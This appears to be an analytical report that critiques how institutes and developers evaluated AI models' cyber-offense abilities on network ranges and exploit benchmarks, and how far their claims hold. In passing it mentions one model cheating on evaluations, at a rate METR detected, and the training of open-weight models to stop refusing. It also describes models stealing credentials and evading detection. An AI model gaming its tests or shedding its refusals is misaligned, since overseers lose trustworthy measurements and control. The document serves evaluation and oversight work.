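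The lack of a security team limits the claim more than any other stated condition. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs lasted more than 15 hours, and nobody was watching for alarms. Irregular's tests of single skills suggest that this matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent in evading detection, about the same as Sol's 51 percent. Zero Energy thus gave full credit for finding and exploiting flaws, which had improved, but hardly tested evasion. If half of all attackers got a foothold and a security team stopped half of those in time, even a model that never failed at anything else would succeed only a quarter of the time. That might be enough for a criminal with many targets, but not for a spy who needs to get into one particular company.

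AISI lists several smaller limits. It had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in a computer's memory, because it worked badly on virtual machines. This may have made some routes to the login secret the models had to steal easier, although Credential Guard does not protect the central database where a Windows domain stores its passwords. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the result is less relevant to companies that install updates within days, though many take months. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in and less to search through. The goal was only to recover one password hash, so the runs do not show that a model could then steal files unnoticed or stay in the network for weeks.

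Turning off the safeguards does not affect the claim about what the model can do, but it limits the claim about who could use that ability. Constantin reported that AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13. According to Thesis9, OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users. The result therefore applies most directly to those users, OpenAI's own staff and anyone who steals the model.

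### What GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative because the conditions were easy. Sol also had no security team to avoid and, as far as the published accounts show, had the same head start. How informative the failures are depends on the number of attempts, which neither Zorz nor Thesis9 gives. Sol's true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent if it failed all of 12 runs, or 71 percent if it failed all of 3.

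The limit at which AISI stopped Sol's runs matters just as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $2.30 per million tokens. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost the same, its median run of $429 used about 187 million tokens. AISI's usual limit on The Last Ones is 100 million. Under that limit, GPT-6 Astra might have failed more than half of its runs, and the results would have suggested a large gap in ability between two models that both succeed when they have enough time. Something similar could have happened to Sol. AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so "did not solve" is more accurate than "cannot solve".

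Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do, by factors of about 2.8 and 2.6, at least for this range and these prices. Many headlines quoted 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, which are the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and a poor guide to a typical one. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. A comparison with people would need the time human experts take to attack the same network.

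### Kimi K3's overall score

Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, so its interval is wide. CAISI attributes this narrow selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" and does not explain further.

Timing may be part of the explanation. CAISI published the assessment on July 23, when people could use K3 but Moonshot had not yet released its weights, which it planned to do by July 27, so the testers probably had to run the model on somebody else's servers. They may have been unwilling to send private tasks through those servers, or the service may have been too slow or too restricted for tests that need many long runs. Secrecy can't be the whole reason, because the institutes did run AISI's own range, The Last Ones, though they may have thought it was no longer worth protecting after several models had solved it.

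Readers need to know which reason applied. Fear of leaks would have affected only the choice of tests, but an unreliable server could also have lowered K3's scores on the tests the institutes did run. Once the weights were released, the institutes could have used their own machines. CAISI updated the page on August 12, but the overall score still comes from ExploitBench alone.

The assessment supports its narrower claims well. K3 did not complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models completed 20 on average. With no successes in 41 tries, the 95 percent interval for K3's success rate has an upper limit of about 9 percent, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap. K3's ExploitBench score of 32 percent includes credit for milestones such as crashing the program, so a hurried reader may wrongly conclude that it finished a third of the tasks.

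On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished one run in ten, and the two most reliable models finished six and seven. If K3 and the model with seven successes were equally good, their eight combined successes would split at least this unevenly about 2 percent of the time. For the model with six, the figure is about 6 percent. K3 also beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, scoring 32 percent to 24 on ExploitBench and reaching step 17 on average to GLM-5.2's 11 on the range. Because the two tests are so different, their agreement is better evidence than either difference alone.

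The claim about "overall cyber capability" is weaker. The score may place K3 too low because it leaves out K3's range results, which look rather better than its exploit results. K3 got 60 percent as far through the network as the best models did, and once got all the way, but it did not finish a single browser exploit. Disclosing the scaffold, the server and the checks for cheating would not fix this. CAISI could easily fix it by also publishing a version of the chart that scores every model on ExploitBench alone, labeled accordingly.

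The institutes also concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. AISI reached nearly the same verdict on Claude Mythos Preview, which had finished three runs in ten. Both verdicts are correct, because a single success proves that a model can do something, but they don't include how often it succeeds. Reporting the cost per success would add that information. The Decoder reported that a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At GLM-5.2's price, one success in ten runs would cost about $460, which is hardly a barrier. K3's price may be different, and a rate based on one success is very uncertain.

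### Whether Beam could be "competent but clearly bounded"

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) runs to more than 150 pages, most of them about training. It covers hacking in Reflection's own assessment of cyber offense and in an independent evaluation by Irregular. The account of Irregular's evaluation fits on one page. M-2's disclosure block showed that one page can hold all twelve answers, provided the author uses the space for them.

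A developer in Reflection's position might run its model on an outside firm's tasks, in a scaffold that nobody has tuned for hacking, and conclude that the model is "competent but clearly bounded". To call the model competent, the developer needs only some real successes on tasks that take skill. Using an outside firm's tasks strengthens this evidence, because the developer could not have picked easy ones. The untuned scaffold doesn't weaken it, since a model that succeeds with mediocre tools would presumably succeed with good ones.

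The developer's failed runs don't support the phrase "clearly bounded." Results from an untuned scaffold give a lower bound on ability, and the developer presents it as an upper bound. The error may be small, since AISI thinks its own untuned tests underestimate open models only slightly, according to The Decoder. But the developer would have to show that this is true of its model and tasks, most directly by tuning the scaffold for a week and checking whether the score changes.

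An easier check is to run a stronger model in the same scaffold. Suppose the developer's model solves 12 of 40 tasks and the stronger one solves 34, including those 12. The 22 tasks that only the stronger model solved are decent evidence of a limit in the developer's model, because the tools were evidently good enough to solve them. The 6 that neither solved are not, because the scaffold may have been at fault. Even the 22 are not conclusive if the scaffold suits the stronger model better.

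Refusals can also look like a lack of ability. In Reflection's safety tests, which covered many kinds of harm, Beam refused or changed the subject on 88.9 percent of harmful requests. It complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones, so it also turned down some requests it should have accepted. If 10 of the 28 failures in the example were refusals, the model solved 12 of the 30 tasks it attempted, or 40 percent instead of 30. People who have the weights can train a model to stop refusing, so the higher figure is closer to what they would get.

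They can also train it to hack better. Reflection found that Beam's results on its evaluation suite kept improving as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with no sign of a plateau. That training used 10,500 graphics processors over four weeks, which a state could repeat but few criminals could. Much less training, aimed only at hacking, might still be enough to extend what the model can do. A report written on release day can't include the results of this later training. The developer could defend a narrower claim, that the released model solved certain tasks and failed others with a particular scaffold and budget.

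Readers should also find out who controlled a report's wording. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. When a developer summarizes an outside firm's results in its own report, it should include a similar note on whether the firm agreed with the summary and whether the firm may publish its own account.

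### Comparing the reports with one another

| Pair | Valid comparison | Invalid comparison | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy and Kimi K3 | Both show what models can do to a network that no security team is watching | 12 of 12 against 1 of 10, as if the ranges were equally hard | Results for one model on both ranges, with the same token limit |
| Kimi K3 and Beam | Both are open models, so neither developer can rely on safeguards after release | K3's ExploitBench score against Beam's score on an outside firm's tasks | Beam's ExploitBench score under CAISI's settings |
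| Zero Energy and Beam | Irregular's results for Beam and the OpenAI models, if they come from the same tasks at the same time | Success in every run on a range against a verdict of "bounded" on separate tasks | The name, version and date of Irregular's task set |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results provide a rough link between the ranges. Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, and fails Zero Energy. Kimi K3 gets only about halfway through The Last Ones, so it would very probably fail Zero Energy too. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how badly K3 would fail, because AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. It also depends on Sol's results being sound, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

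Forecasts rely on similar links. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by four to six months. On The Last Ones, the lag was about seven months. Counting from November 2026, these lags would put the date between March and June 2027. The NCSC's vaguer date is more defensible because, unlike Zero Energy, The Last Ones has a planted route, and nobody has measured how far open models lag at finding a route themselves.

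Comparisons with GLM-5.2 don't establish that Beam is weaker than Kimi K3 at hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker than K3 at hacking, and Reflection describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2, but Reflection was describing general performance. Two models that are equally good at coding and reasoning may differ a great deal in exploiting browser flaws. The missing comparison between Beam and K3 is the easiest of the three gaps to close, because anyone with the weights and the computing power can run the public benchmark on Beam.

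Irregular could compare Beam with the OpenAI models, since it has tested all of them. But Irregular's *FrontierCyber* treats two scores on the benchmark of that name as comparable only if they come from the same snapshot of the benchmark and the same time. In the benchmark, models attack real phones, databases and other systems with no planted flaws. Every challenge fixes the starting position, the tools and the goal, and a hidden flag proves success. But the systems keep changing, and flaws that were secret in June may be public by September. Readers therefore can't use a FrontierCyber score for comparison if a report cites it without the snapshot and date.

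Difficulty levels need similar care. Irregular predicts how hard each challenge will be before any model attempts it, then checks the predictions against the results. This may explain why GPT-6 Astra did better on its Hard challenges than on its Medium ones. A developer that said its model's limit was "at the Hard level" would be relying partly on these predictions.

### When every answer is complete

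AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened network, while Irregular found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, because the testers used different targets and Irregular specified "fully" hardened ones. But the model's rating depends on what counts as hardened. For new kinds of attack, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires success from start to finish "against hardened targets", and AISI judged that its results support a Critical rating.

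Even with perfect answers to all twelve questions, a reader could not tell whether Zero Energy, which has encrypted traffic but no security team, counts as hardened in OpenAI's sense, or whether an attack that began with a foothold counts as running from start to finish. OpenAI has to define both terms, preferably with an example of a target that qualifies and one that narrowly does not.

How much the remaining doubt matters depends on the decision. When OpenAI first announced precautions for Astra, it said only that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. That is a sensible standard for a developer deciding whether to restrict a model, and 23 successes in 23 completed runs easily meet it, regardless of what the router did. A company's security chief who wants to know whether the same model could get into a well-run network needs stronger evidence. The NCSC warned against treating the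 result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. It did think it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. It also thought defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, but Zero Energy did not test detection, so the NCSC must have based that judgment on something other than these runs.
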